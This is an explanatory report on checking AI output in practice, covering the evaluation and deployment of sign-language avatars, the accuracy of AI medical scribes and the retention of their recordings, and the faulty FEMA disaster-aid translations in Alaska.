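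| Deaf raters with one another | no | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The tuned distance does almost as well as a human rater in the first column of results, mostly because it separates better systems from worse ones. It is little help in finding a single system's worst clips, which is what a deployer that has already bought an avatar needs to do. Likelihood is better at this and is also the most consistent measure across systems and languages.

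But likelihood is not reliable enough to approve a clip. The second version of sign.mt scored much worse on average than the first (−67.6 against −39.3), but the raters preferred it. This comparison is rough because the raters did not score the two versions on identical sets of clips. A deployer may also have trouble running the check, which needs a good model for turning the particular sign language into text. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers rarely release such models.

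The human ratings have limits too. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.36 between different raters and 0.49 when the same raters scored the same clips twice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that nobody has clearly defined what makes a signed translation good. A deployer can avoid some of this vagueness by asking viewers what a clip means instead of how good it is.

### Scoring the video against the text

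SiLVERScore tries to avoid both the human-signed reference and the step of turning signing into text. It cuts the video into short overlapping windows and gives each window i a vector Sᵢ and each word j of the text a vector Wⱼ. It then compares every window with every word:

E(i, j) = Sᵢ · Wⱼ

The program gives extra weight to the strongest matches, adds up the weighted matches for each window, and averages the totals. Because it works from the video itself, it could in principle detect a wrong direction or a missing expression that doesn't show up in another program's written version of the signing.

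Imai and colleagues tested the metric on German weather forecasts and everyday Chinese sentences. Given one correct pair of video and text and one random pair, it scored the correct pair higher about 99% of the time. BLEU based on four-word sequences did so 72% of the time on the German set, but BLEU based on single words reached 95% there and 99% on the Chinese set. The success of single-word BLEU suggests that telling a correct pair from a random one is not very hard.

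The team also reordered the words of the text without changing the meaning, and SiLVERScore stayed fairly steady. This is useful, but the score might stay just as steady if Mary and John swapped roles as giver and receiver. A test with random pairs doesn't show whether it would.

It is similarly unclear whether SiLVERScore reflects facial expression. BLEU scores fell as signing became more expressive, with a correlation of −0.20, while SiLVERScore's correlation with expressiveness was close to zero. This could mean that SiLVERScore works well on expressive signing or that expression has no effect on it. To find out, a tester would have to remove a headshake or a raised eyebrow and see whether the score drops.

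SiLVERScore also needs training on the kind of material it scores, and Imai and colleagues treat its use on other subjects and datasets as an open challenge. It translates the German or Chinese text into English with Google Translate before the comparison, which adds a machine translation that the deployer may be unable to check. For now it is better suited to developers comparing versions of a system than to a hospital deciding whether to release a clip.

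### The case for avatars

Human interpreters are scarce. According to Sixth Tone, China has 20.5 million people with hearing disabilities but only a handful of universities and colleges that offer degrees in sign language interpreting. A station could not keep an interpreter on every platform in case a train is late. Written announcements don't fully solve the problem, because for many deaf people the written language is a second language, and some find it hard to read.

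Avatars could also sign material that nobody translates now. The British Deaf Association, which says it is neither for nor against AI signing, thinks a massive increase in translated government and company websites could be a tremendous step forward. One deaf contributor to its discussions suggested that confidentiality might improve, which could matter to someone who knows all the local interpreters.

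The University of Surrey leads SignGPT, a five-year project with £8.45 million of public money to translate in both directions between spoken and signed language. Silence Speaks, a British avatar company, is targeting retail, transport and healthcare, but acknowledges that accuracy across dialects remains a problem. *Improving the accessibility of public transport with AI* (STFC Hartree Centre, 2025) describes the centre's work with its partner InSignLanguage on a translator from BSL into English. Unlike an avatar on a screen, the translator would let a deaf passenger ask a question.

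Atwell and colleagues surveyed deaf and hard-of-hearing people about sign language technology between June 2024 and May 2025. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups, but received only 42 responses, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and 9 hearing people. More than 80% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents expected services to become more available.

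| Should sign language technologies be developed? | Yes | No | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaf | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Hard of hearing | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hearing | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Many who chose "other" wanted conditions, such as involving deaf researchers at every stage. The most common concerns were that hearing people would make the money and that few deaf people would lead or contribute, each chosen by 28 of the 42. Among deaf respondents, 52% worried about how well the systems would perform. One respondent feared that even useless products would make hearing people less willing to provide anything else, because they would think an app already met the need.

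The survey is too small to show what deaf people in general want. Its questionnaire was available in ten written languages but no sign language, which probably excluded some of the people with most to gain from signed information. The researchers, all hearing, acknowledge these limits. Still, respondents mostly wanted the technology and distrusted the people likely to control it, so their answers give a buyer no reason to assume that deaf customers will be either grateful or hostile.

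### Where deaf organisations draw the line

The World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WFD and WASLI, 2018) objected to using avatars for live, complex or important information, including news, political announcements and public emergencies. They accepted avatars for fixed, pre-recorded customer information, such as where to queue in a hotel or station, if deaf people had advised on the signed sentences and no interaction was needed.

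Avatars have improved since 2018, but organisations have since drawn much the same boundary. RNID, the British charity for people who are deaf or have hearing loss, suggests in *AI and British Sign Language* (2025) that most people might accept transport information from an avatar but perhaps not a cancer diagnosis. The British Deaf Association warns that errors in healthcare, legal or emergency settings could be life-threatening, and wants government to help set up a quality and safety framework. It also asks who is liable when an AI mistranslates, a question a buyer should settle in the contract.

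*Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), written for the European Union of the Deaf, sets out eleven principles. They include telling viewers when AI generated the signing, having deaf people from across the community test it, and handling complaints and providing remedies in the national sign language. Deaf people would keep the right to a human interpreter, especially in courts, medical appointments, schools and emergencies.

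Venade also demands that developers train on recordings of native deaf signers and never on interpreters at work, which would rule out some existing systems. An and colleagues acknowledge that interpreters produced one of the main Chinese collections that SignFLIP uses, so the signing in it starts from text and may not represent how deaf people sign to one another. If avatars fill the web with stilted signing, the next system may learn from that too, much as bad Greenlandic pages can end up in training data.

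The need for checking, as well as dignity, is a reason to treat fixed and live content differently. A deaf reviewer can watch a recorded clip before anyone relies on it, but has no time to correct a live announcement. The county emergency office therefore should not treat an avatar as it treats the machine translation of its wildfire order. Before the fire season, it can film deaf signers giving the standard orders, and it can show the road names as text and on a map.

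### Public deployments and their failures

The best-documented failure is from Chinese television, where several major channels used avatars to translate live coverage of the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics into sign language. A researcher who described the work in Sixth Tone transcribed the signing with colleagues, translated it back and compared it with the original audio. They found that a significant amount of key information was missing or distorted. Deaf people had trouble understanding the avatars, whose handshapes, facial expressions and mouth movements were often wrong.

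Deaf people had similar trouble when they read the team's transcripts instead of watching the videos, so better animation alone would not have fixed the broadcasts. The avatars were also signing the wrong sentences. Hearing commentators, meanwhile, praised the avatars as technology used for good.

CNLSE's *Sign Language Avatars* describes a similar but smaller episode in Germany, where a company sold avatar kits to towns across the country in autumn 2023. The sales drew favourable press coverage and criticism from a local deaf initiative. The towns could easily have mistaken the press coverage for evidence that the signing was good.

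Simple announcements have gone better. The British Deaf Association accepted in its 2025 paper that English-to-BSL translation on station displays appears to work effectively. The paper gives no comprehension figures, but the association's view carries some weight because it has no product to sell and criticises the industry elsewhere in the paper. Stations also repeat a small set of messages, which deaf signers can check one by one.

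Claims for more general systems are harder to assess. AccessibleEU's *AI-powered sign language interpreter* describes a product that translates speech into ASL, BSL and other sign languages inside video calls and online services, and states that it has benefited more than 10,000 users. That figure doesn't show how many users understood the signing, and it might include people who gave up after a minute.

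It is also unclear how much AI signing British public bodies have bought. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025) argue for deaf-led procurement in *BSL Is Not for Sale*. According to About Access' *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*, they warn that public bodies are already planning, piloting and deploying AI signing systems in healthcare, education, employment and digital government. Two months later, a minister told Parliament that the government was "not aware of any cross-Government" procurement of this kind (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Both statements can be true, because a hospital or council can buy an avatar without a cross-government contract.

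British deployers will have to wait for clearer public guidance. RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026) announces a project to ask BSL signers how and where organisations should use the technology. A few months earlier, the charity had described the project as the first deliberative one of its kind anywhere. Companies had been selling avatars for years before it began.

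### Testing an avatar before release

Suppose a bus station wants an avatar to sign 60 fixed announcements about delays, closures and changes of stop. It should first have a deaf signer, instead of the avatar, record any message that could put someone in danger if the signing were wrong. It should keep the written version on the screen throughout.

The station then needs fluent deaf raters who use the local sign language and differ in age and background. Hearing interpreters can help but shouldn't replace them. Imashev and Alizadeh describe an online study of 12 deaf signers and 6 interpreters in which the interpreters were more optimistic about avatars for live translation. They also cite a Greek pilot in which people who learned to sign later in life were apparently more forgiving of a weak avatar than native signers were.

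Ratings need not be expensive. Jiang and colleagues' raters judged about 100 clips an hour for roughly $40. At that rate, having five people each rate all 60 announcements would take three hours of paid time in total and cost about $120. Recruiting the raters and testing comprehension would add to this, but the total would still be affordable for a station that can pay for an avatar.

**Comprehension questions** should come before any rating. The viewer watches a clip without the written text, and a deaf facilitator then asks in sign, for example, where the bus will stop or what the passenger should do. Asking "Did you understand?" is not enough, because people can wrongly believe they understood. The viewer should also answer in sign, so that the test doesn't measure reading and writing.

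The questions need careful translation. Imashev and Alizadeh recorded a standard questionnaire about robots as signed video and found that "competent" and "intelligent" had the same sign. Viewers could have taken "machinelike" to mean "looks like a car", so the team changed it to "looks like a robot". In the online study, every participant made several video calls to an interpreter for help with the questions. A deployer should try its questions on a few deaf people who won't take part in the test.

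The station should mix in the same messages signed by a human. Imashev and Alizadeh report a later study in which 12 deaf signers rated, from 0 to 100, how well they understood short sentences. The human averaged 99, an older rule-based avatar 90, the team's own avatar 85 and SignMT's stick figure 38. Viewers thought the team's avatar looked more natural than the rule-based one but understood it no better. In an earlier study, ten signers preferred one avatar's facial expressions but translated another's sentences more accurately.

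Imashev and Alizadeh conclude that short phrases don't fully show what an avatar can do, so the scores of 85 and 90 may be too high for a message about a cancelled connection. Small groups also leave a lot of doubt, since up to 22% of passengers could misunderstand an announcement even if all 12 viewers understand it.

The facilitator should test facial grammar with pairs of clips that differ in only one feature. One clip might say that the bus stops here, while the other asks whether it does or adds a headshake to say that it doesn't. Other pairs can reverse the direction of a verb or change which stop the signer points to. Viewers who guess between two meanings will be right about half the time, so 7 correct answers out of 12 would not show that they understood the avatar. Guessing would produce 10 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time, but the avatar still fails if two of the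 12 viewers misread it and everyone understands the human version.

Finally, the test should take place in the station, on the screen passengers will use. Some of Imashev and Alizadeh's participants asked the team to move the laptop, and a small screen made it hard to see the whole figure. If an avatar appears in a corner under an advertisement, passengers may miss the raised eyebrows that everyone saw in the test room.

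After release, the station needs a way for passengers to complain in sign, for example by sending a video. A named group of deaf reviewers should have the power to remove a message, or the whole avatar, without a hearing manager's approval. The reviewers also need to see new announcements before they go live, including those that come from a software update.

### When co-creation is only nominal

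Almost every developer now promises to work with deaf people, often calling this co-creation. De Meulder and colleagues examined two European projects, SignON and EASIER, which aimed to build apps that translate between signed and spoken languages. The projects ran from 2021 to 2023 with grants of €5.6 million and €4 million. The European Union of the Deaf was a full partner in both and led the work on user involvement, but neither project had a deaf academic as principal investigator.

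SignON described itself as strongly committed to co-creation and held many community events, but its plan included no structured point at which deaf users would see the technology during development. The events mostly introduced people to the idea, and developers got little or no feedback on the system they were building. EASIER did better, with two rounds in which deaf people saw and judged unfinished work.

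Some developers avoided showing prototypes because deaf audiences had reacted badly to earlier ones. Their reluctance is understandable, but getting such reactions is the main reason to consult deaf audiences. De Meulder and colleagues argue that poor ratings are useful because they show funders how far the technology has to go. Deaf partners also did a good deal of invisible work, such as teaching hearing colleagues how to address deaf audiences and finding participants through personal contacts.

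The evidence comes from informal observations by people on the projects, two of whom worked for the European Union of the Deaf, so other partners might describe events differently. The consultation had some effect, as users rejected several proposed uses and SignON narrowed its plans to low-risk situations, with hospitality as the main example.

The researcher in Sixth Tone had a similar experience as a consultant to a large Chinese technology company. The developers were welcoming, but the project was well advanced, and they did not fully act on a warning that the product would disappoint its users. Hickman and colleagues make the same complaint about British services, where deaf people test finished systems more often than they help design them. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which published their report, describes the barriers as procedural, not technical or financial.

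A buyer can ask a vendor how deaf people were involved. The vendor should be able to name a feature or use it dropped because deaf reviewers objected, and say who was paid, who saw the system before it was finished, and who could have stopped the release. If deaf people appear only in the promotional video, the buyer should choose another vendor. The buyer should also check that the video shows the avatar, because Sixth Tone reports that some companies have advertised with human signers and then released something much worse.

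## Medical transcription

A clinic that uses an ambient scribe can read the output, unlike a hearing manager who buys a signing avatar. Whether anyone can check a note against the conversation depends on what record of the visit the clinic keeps and how soon the doctor reads the draft.

### From microphone to signed note

A microphone in the room, often on the doctor's phone, records the visit, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A single wrong word can change the clinical meaning. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from simulated consultations with added noise. In the transcripts, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs could manage only "three or four steps", and two hours of pain became two days.

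The software also has to identify who is speaking, usually by grouping stretches of speech that sound like the same voice. This is harder when people interrupt each other or a relative answers for the patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's and another attributed the clinician's remark about side effects to the patient. A doctor who sees only the note can't tell whether the mix-up happened when the software grouped the voices or in the next step.

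In that next step, a language model turns the transcript into a structured note with a history, examination findings, a diagnosis and a plan. It has to leave out most of the conversation, so a missing detail may be a sound omission or a serious error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found that the models also added things. One doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand.

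Two of the products wrote physical examination findings for telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still contained an examination section describing the rash.

The doctor then reads, edits and signs the draft. The signed version enters the medical record, where other clinicians, insurers and the patient may rely on it. The clinic or its vendor keeps the recording and transcript for a while or deletes them.

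A scribe that works from sound alone also misses anything that isn't said aloud, such as the label on a pill bottle the patient holds up. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions.

### Why pauses produce invented text

During a pause, the audio gives a speech recogniser's decoder almost no information about the next word, so the decoder relies more on the words it has already written. It should write nothing, but it may continue the sentence or add a stock phrase.

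*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence and the source of the figure of about 1% given earlier. In spring 2023, the researchers ran Whisper twice on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for text that changed between runs and was longer than the human transcript. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and one about egg wash the second time.

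The team checked by hand and confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that comes out the same way twice.

Invented text was disproportionately common in recordings with long stretches without speech, which are typical of aphasia. Speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words in 15.5 seconds, while the other speakers averaged 16 words in 7.8 seconds. Patients who are breathless or searching for words in a second language may pause similarly, so an average error rate could understate the risk for the patients who find it hardest to explain themselves.

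These results describe Whisper as it was in 2023, and developers have reduced the problem since. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a modified version invented nothing harmful on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, although it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. But *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other speech systems on files of noise without speech, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of them. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%. Its developers assembled the test themselves, and results on pure noise are weak evidence of how often a scribe invents something in an ordinary visit.

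A vendor's transcription system may have Whisper's faults even if it doesn't use Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that developers have trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, including their hallucinated text.

### What word error rate misses

Vendors usually report the accuracy of speech recognition as word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with a human one:

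WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript.

Suppose a patient says, "Well I have had no chest pain this week but I do get a bit breathless on the stairs now." If the software drops "no" from this 20-word sentence, the error rate is 5%, and the transcript records chest pain that the patient denied. If it drops "well", "do", "a", "bit" and "now" instead, the error rate is 25%, but a doctor reading the transcript would learn nearly the same thing. In a consultation of 2,000 words, losing "no" would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate.

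The measure also fails on silent recordings. The human transcript has no words, so N is zero and the formula gives no result, however much text the software invents.

Jiang and colleagues tested how far word error rate and safety can diverge. They added noise recorded in offices, cafeterias and traffic to 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio. Whisper transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and the same language model turned each transcript into a structured note. GPT-5.2 then scored the notes from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A score of 1 or 2 meant the note was unsafe, for example because it gave the wrong dose or left out a warning sign.

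The mildest noise raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%. The share of unsafe notes doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%, or from 37 consultations to 74.

The doubling shouldn't be treated as a constant. Slightly louder noise produced slightly fewer unsafe notes (25.7%), probably because the damage depends on which words the noise covers. With the loudest noise, 40.4% of notes were unsafe. A language model did the scoring, and the system was a research set-up, not a commercial scribe. The more general finding is that the notes became much less safe while the error rate barely changed.

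Background speech was far worse than steady noise. Even with speech mixed in at the mildest level, 67% of the notes were unsafe. For a clinic, a conversation behind a curtain is therefore a greater concern than noise from the air conditioning.

*WER is Unaware* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using experts' ratings of clinical risk. It also offers a language model that its developers found could classify the risk about as accurately as people. A buyer can ask a vendor for a simpler measure, a count of the negations, drugs, doses and speakers that the system gets wrong in rooms like the clinic's.

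### How often the notes are wrong

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes on scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then looked for errors in the scribes' drafts. They found 127 errors, and 31 of the 44 drafts (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

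Error rates were lower in real visits. In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had misattributed or included by mistake in 9.3%. About 5% of the drafts had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. The physicians had volunteered to use the scribe, and they could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing.

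The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

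Some of the recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks. The human writers also had an advantage because they did not work under real clinic conditions (Awesome Capital, 2026). A tired doctor with a full waiting room might write a worse note. The rating scale is also imprecise. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency notes in which two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.07. The consistent direction of the Veterans result is therefore more convincing than the size of the gap.

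The figure of one note in three comes from Fox and colleagues, who had a language model check 565 notes from the three scribes. It suggested thousands of possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important, and a third settled their disagreements. 618 errors remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of them. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share falls to 24.8%.

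The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. The team re-examined the suggested errors in 115 of the notes under different standards:

| Reviewer | Suggested errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter model, told to reject anything defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
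| Stricter model, told to review as someone would before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, checked samples. Between them they upheld 32 of 33 verified errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any possible error they are shown. A careful doctor would probably want to correct more than one in three notes. Fox is also affiliated with Composo, which evaluates AI systems and stands to gain if hospitals want more checking.

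Developers can fairly reply that doctors make mistakes too. Fox and colleagues had no human notes to compare, but they cite a vendor's study of its own scribe, which found invented details in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. This supports the developers' point, although the scribe did worse. Another vendor reported errors in 24.4% of notes with an automated reviewer and 6.2% with unaided clinicians.

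Some published rates look much lower because they are measured per sentence rather than per note. A vendor-affiliated study found inventions in 1.47% of note sentences. If inventions occurred independently across sentences, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^20).

### How Ontario bought its scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that accuracy can count for little when a government chooses AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, scored bidders out of 530 points and approved 20 vendors for doctors to buy from.

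| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score on any criterion. A bidder that scored zero for both accuracy and security could still have reached 447 points.

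All 20 approved products made errors in the accuracy test, which used two simulated recordings. Twelve wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. These counts show how widespread the errors were, but two recordings are too few to show how often each product makes them. The test took place before the arrangement began in April 2025, and the vendors have probably updated their products since.

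The vendors also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nothing stopped a vendor from generating several notes from the same recording and submitting the best one.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy and security more weight, replying that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave them enough weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims was a more important finding than the fabrications that made headlines.

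*Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (105.9 The Region, 2026) reports that the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. The auditor found that guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

### What clinicians gain

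The measured time savings from AI scribes are modest. Medical Economics (2026) describes a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles. Concordance reports that one scribe saved under 10% of the time and that the other's saving was not statistically significant. Both improved clinicians' wellbeing. According to a newsletter by Patel, a study of more than 8,500 clinicians at five health systems found that they spent 13 fewer minutes a day in the electronic record.

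Better wellbeing is a benefit, since exhausted doctors may make mistakes or leave the profession. But neither result shows the notes are safe. Fox and colleagues point out that a large randomised trial of two scribes collected reports of errors by survey and did not audit the notes. A University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers also found little evidence on the risks, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

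### Clinician sign-off

Fox and colleagues explain that the regulator in Great Britain does not class a scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device, on the basis that a clinician will review the summary. But NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rates and audit their own notes.

A doctor reviewing a draft has to notice what is wrong and remember what is missing. Biro argues that omissions may be the hardest errors to catch because nothing on the page reminds the doctor of them, especially after several more patients. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came after more than 21 hours. They may have signed the notes at other times, but a doctor who leaves the paperwork until evening also has to recall visits from hours earlier.

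Invented details can also look like careful work. One patient said a pain had started yesterday, and the scribe wrote that it began "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". A doctor skimming for anything odd could easily miss this.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does not measure how many errors doctors catch before signing. The nearest evidence is a study it cites, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and were about as likely to catch omissions as false statements. Doctors might do better with notes about patients they have just seen, or worse if they are reviewing 20 notes in a row.

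Records of editing are harder to interpret. Physicians in the Davis pilot left 15% of notes unedited, but many drafts had no errors. The average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in the drafts are unlikely to explain that whole range, so some physicians were probably checking much less carefully than others, or cared less about style.

Careful checking also takes time. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day, a saving of 13 minutes a day is 39 seconds per visit. That saving presumably already allows for whatever checking the doctors did, so another 39 seconds of checking per note would use it up. Doctors could not routinely listen to the recordings, because replaying 20 visits of 15 minutes would take five hours.

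A doctor with limited time should look first where scribes fail most seriously. Based on their audit, Fox and colleagues suggest checking:

- whether the allergies, drugs and doses match what people said
- whether the note describes an examination that didn't happen
- whether the patient's name and sex are right, if the record doesn't supply them
- whether the note includes the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient
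- whether it records a planned test or prescription as already done

The doctor should do this before the next patient comes in. It also helps to state the diagnosis, doses and plan aloud at the end of the visit, which gives the scribe a clear version to record and the patient a chance to object.

Software can require a doctor to tick a box confirming the review, as Ontario's auditor recommended, or can block signing for the first minute. These measures make clear who is responsible, but a doctor can tick a box or wait a minute without reading anything.

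### Why deleting the recording matters

If the software drops "no" from "no chest pain", the transcript will read "chest pain", and so will the note based on it. A reviewer or a second AI model comparing the two will find no discrepancy. They would need the recording to find the error.

If the clinic deletes the recording but keeps the transcript, it can still find errors that the language model made when it wrote the note, but it usually can't find errors in the transcript. If it deletes both, it can check the note only against people's memories, and the doctor's may have been influenced by reading the draft. Without the recording, the clinic also can't run the audio through another speech recogniser, or through the same one twice, which is how Koenecke and colleagues found text that Whisper had invented.

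Privacy is still a strong reason to delete recordings. A recording of a consultation contains far more than the note, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives, and confidences that a thoughtful doctor would leave out. Someone could steal it, demand it in a lawsuit or use it to train another product. Patients who know that a clinic keeps recordings may also say less, which could do more medical harm than a transcription error.

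Ontario's auditor reports that in September 2024 an unapproved AI tool recorded a hospital meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The auditor also found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no outside security audit, and that the province relied on vendors' own statements that they stored data in Canada. A clinic that can't find out how a vendor protects its recordings has good reason to want them deleted.

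### Partial remedies

**Short retention** is the best compromise for most clinics. The clinic can keep the recording until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had a few weeks to read it, then delete it automatically. Until then, it should restrict who can listen and forbid the vendor to train on the recording. The recording won't be available to check errors found after it is deleted. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a patient who found mistakes in AI-written notes while claiming short-term disability benefits, after other clinicians had copied the mistakes into later notes. A patient who expects a dispute should be able to ask the clinic to keep the recording longer.

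**Links from each sentence of the note to the transcript** make checking faster, because the doctor can click on a surprising statement and see where it came from. Jiang and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check. A language model had to attach an exact quotation to each important statement, a second pass removed statements without support, and a simple program discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the transcript. With the loudest steady noise, the share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5%. With loud background speech, it fell from 91.5% to 71.0%, which would still be far too high for any clinic.

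A link to a wrong transcript makes the error look well supported, so links should play the matching few seconds of audio as well as show the words. This is possible only while the recording exists. Readers can't use links to check for omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to click on.

**A second model** can compare the note with the transcript, but it has a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error, so guessing would identify the faulty note 50% of the time. The checkers scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing.

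The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, roughly the rate in the Davis pilot, this checker would flag about 66 of them, along with 51 complete notes. A little over half its flags would be correct, but it would miss 114 notes with omissions. A clinic would have to measure its own rates, because the thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial scribes.

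**Sampled audits** can show whether the scribe is getting worse and which visits it gets wrong. Someone other than the treating doctor should compare a random sample of notes with the recordings, with the patients' consent. The clinic should add visits with noise, strong accents, long pauses or several people in the room, and report those results separately. Samples need to be fairly large, as with translations. For example, with the 115 notes in Fox and colleagues' subset, the share with an error could be anywhere between about 21% and 37%.

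The full automated audit cost about $530 for 565 notes, or less than a dollar each, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the method sends complete transcripts to two AI companies, which requires separate privacy approval. It also doesn't use the audio, so a clinic would still need people to check for misrecognised words.

**Patients who read their notes** can check them against their own memory of the visit. They will probably notice if the note lists their spouse's tablets as theirs or describes an examination that never took place. They are less likely to notice a wrong abbreviation or a missing test they didn't know they needed, and many will never open the note. A plain-language summary would help, as long as the clinic doesn't have another model write it from the same faulty note. Patients with aphasia may need someone to go through the note with them, because aphasia can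 cause pauses that make invented sentences more likely and can also make it hard to read the note and dispute it.

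## After release: how errors come to light and get corrected

Patients can check a medical note against their memory of the visit, but readers of a faulty public notice often have nothing to compare it with. Whether the error gets corrected depends on someone noticing it and on the publisher listening to them. The best-documented example comes from western Alaska.

### The disaster-aid papers in Alaska

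In September 2022, the remnants of Typhoon Merbok destroyed homes, fish camps and hunting gear along Alaska's west coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to tell residents how to apply for money. About 10,000 people in the region speak Yugtun, or Central Yup'ik, often as their first language. Farther north, about 3,000 speak Iñupiaq. FEMA ordered translations into both languages from Accent on Languages, a California company that already had a contract with FEMA's parent department.

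KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023), the local radio report that exposed the case, describes at least half a dozen faulty documents. The Yugtun version of one news release replaced "State News Desk" with words meaning "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". Gary Holton, a linguist who had spent 20 years documenting Alaska's languages, recognised whole phrases from folklore that a researcher had collected in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023) reports that Holton searched an online archive of those texts and got "hit after hit". A brochure for Iñupiaq speakers was in the script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

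FEMA's staff could have caught the error in the brochure without knowing any of these languages, because Iñupiaq uses mostly Latin letters and the Inuktitut script looks nothing like Latin letters. Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesperson, told KYUK that he had been suspicious from the beginning because the text looked "hieroglyphic". FEMA still put the translations on its website and sent them to at least two radio stations and two newspapers.

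In October, staff of Alaska's members of Congress received the Iñupiaq version at the state's largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives, and two of the offices told FEMA that the translations had many problems. FEMA removed the documents from its website and hired an Alaska-based company. MultiLingual's *Gibberish translations marred disaster relief effort in Alaska* notes that FEMA did this quietly. The public found out in January 2023, after KYUK's translator, Julia Jimmie, could not understand the documents. Neither KYUK nor Thiessen describes any attempt to reach people who already had the faulty translations.

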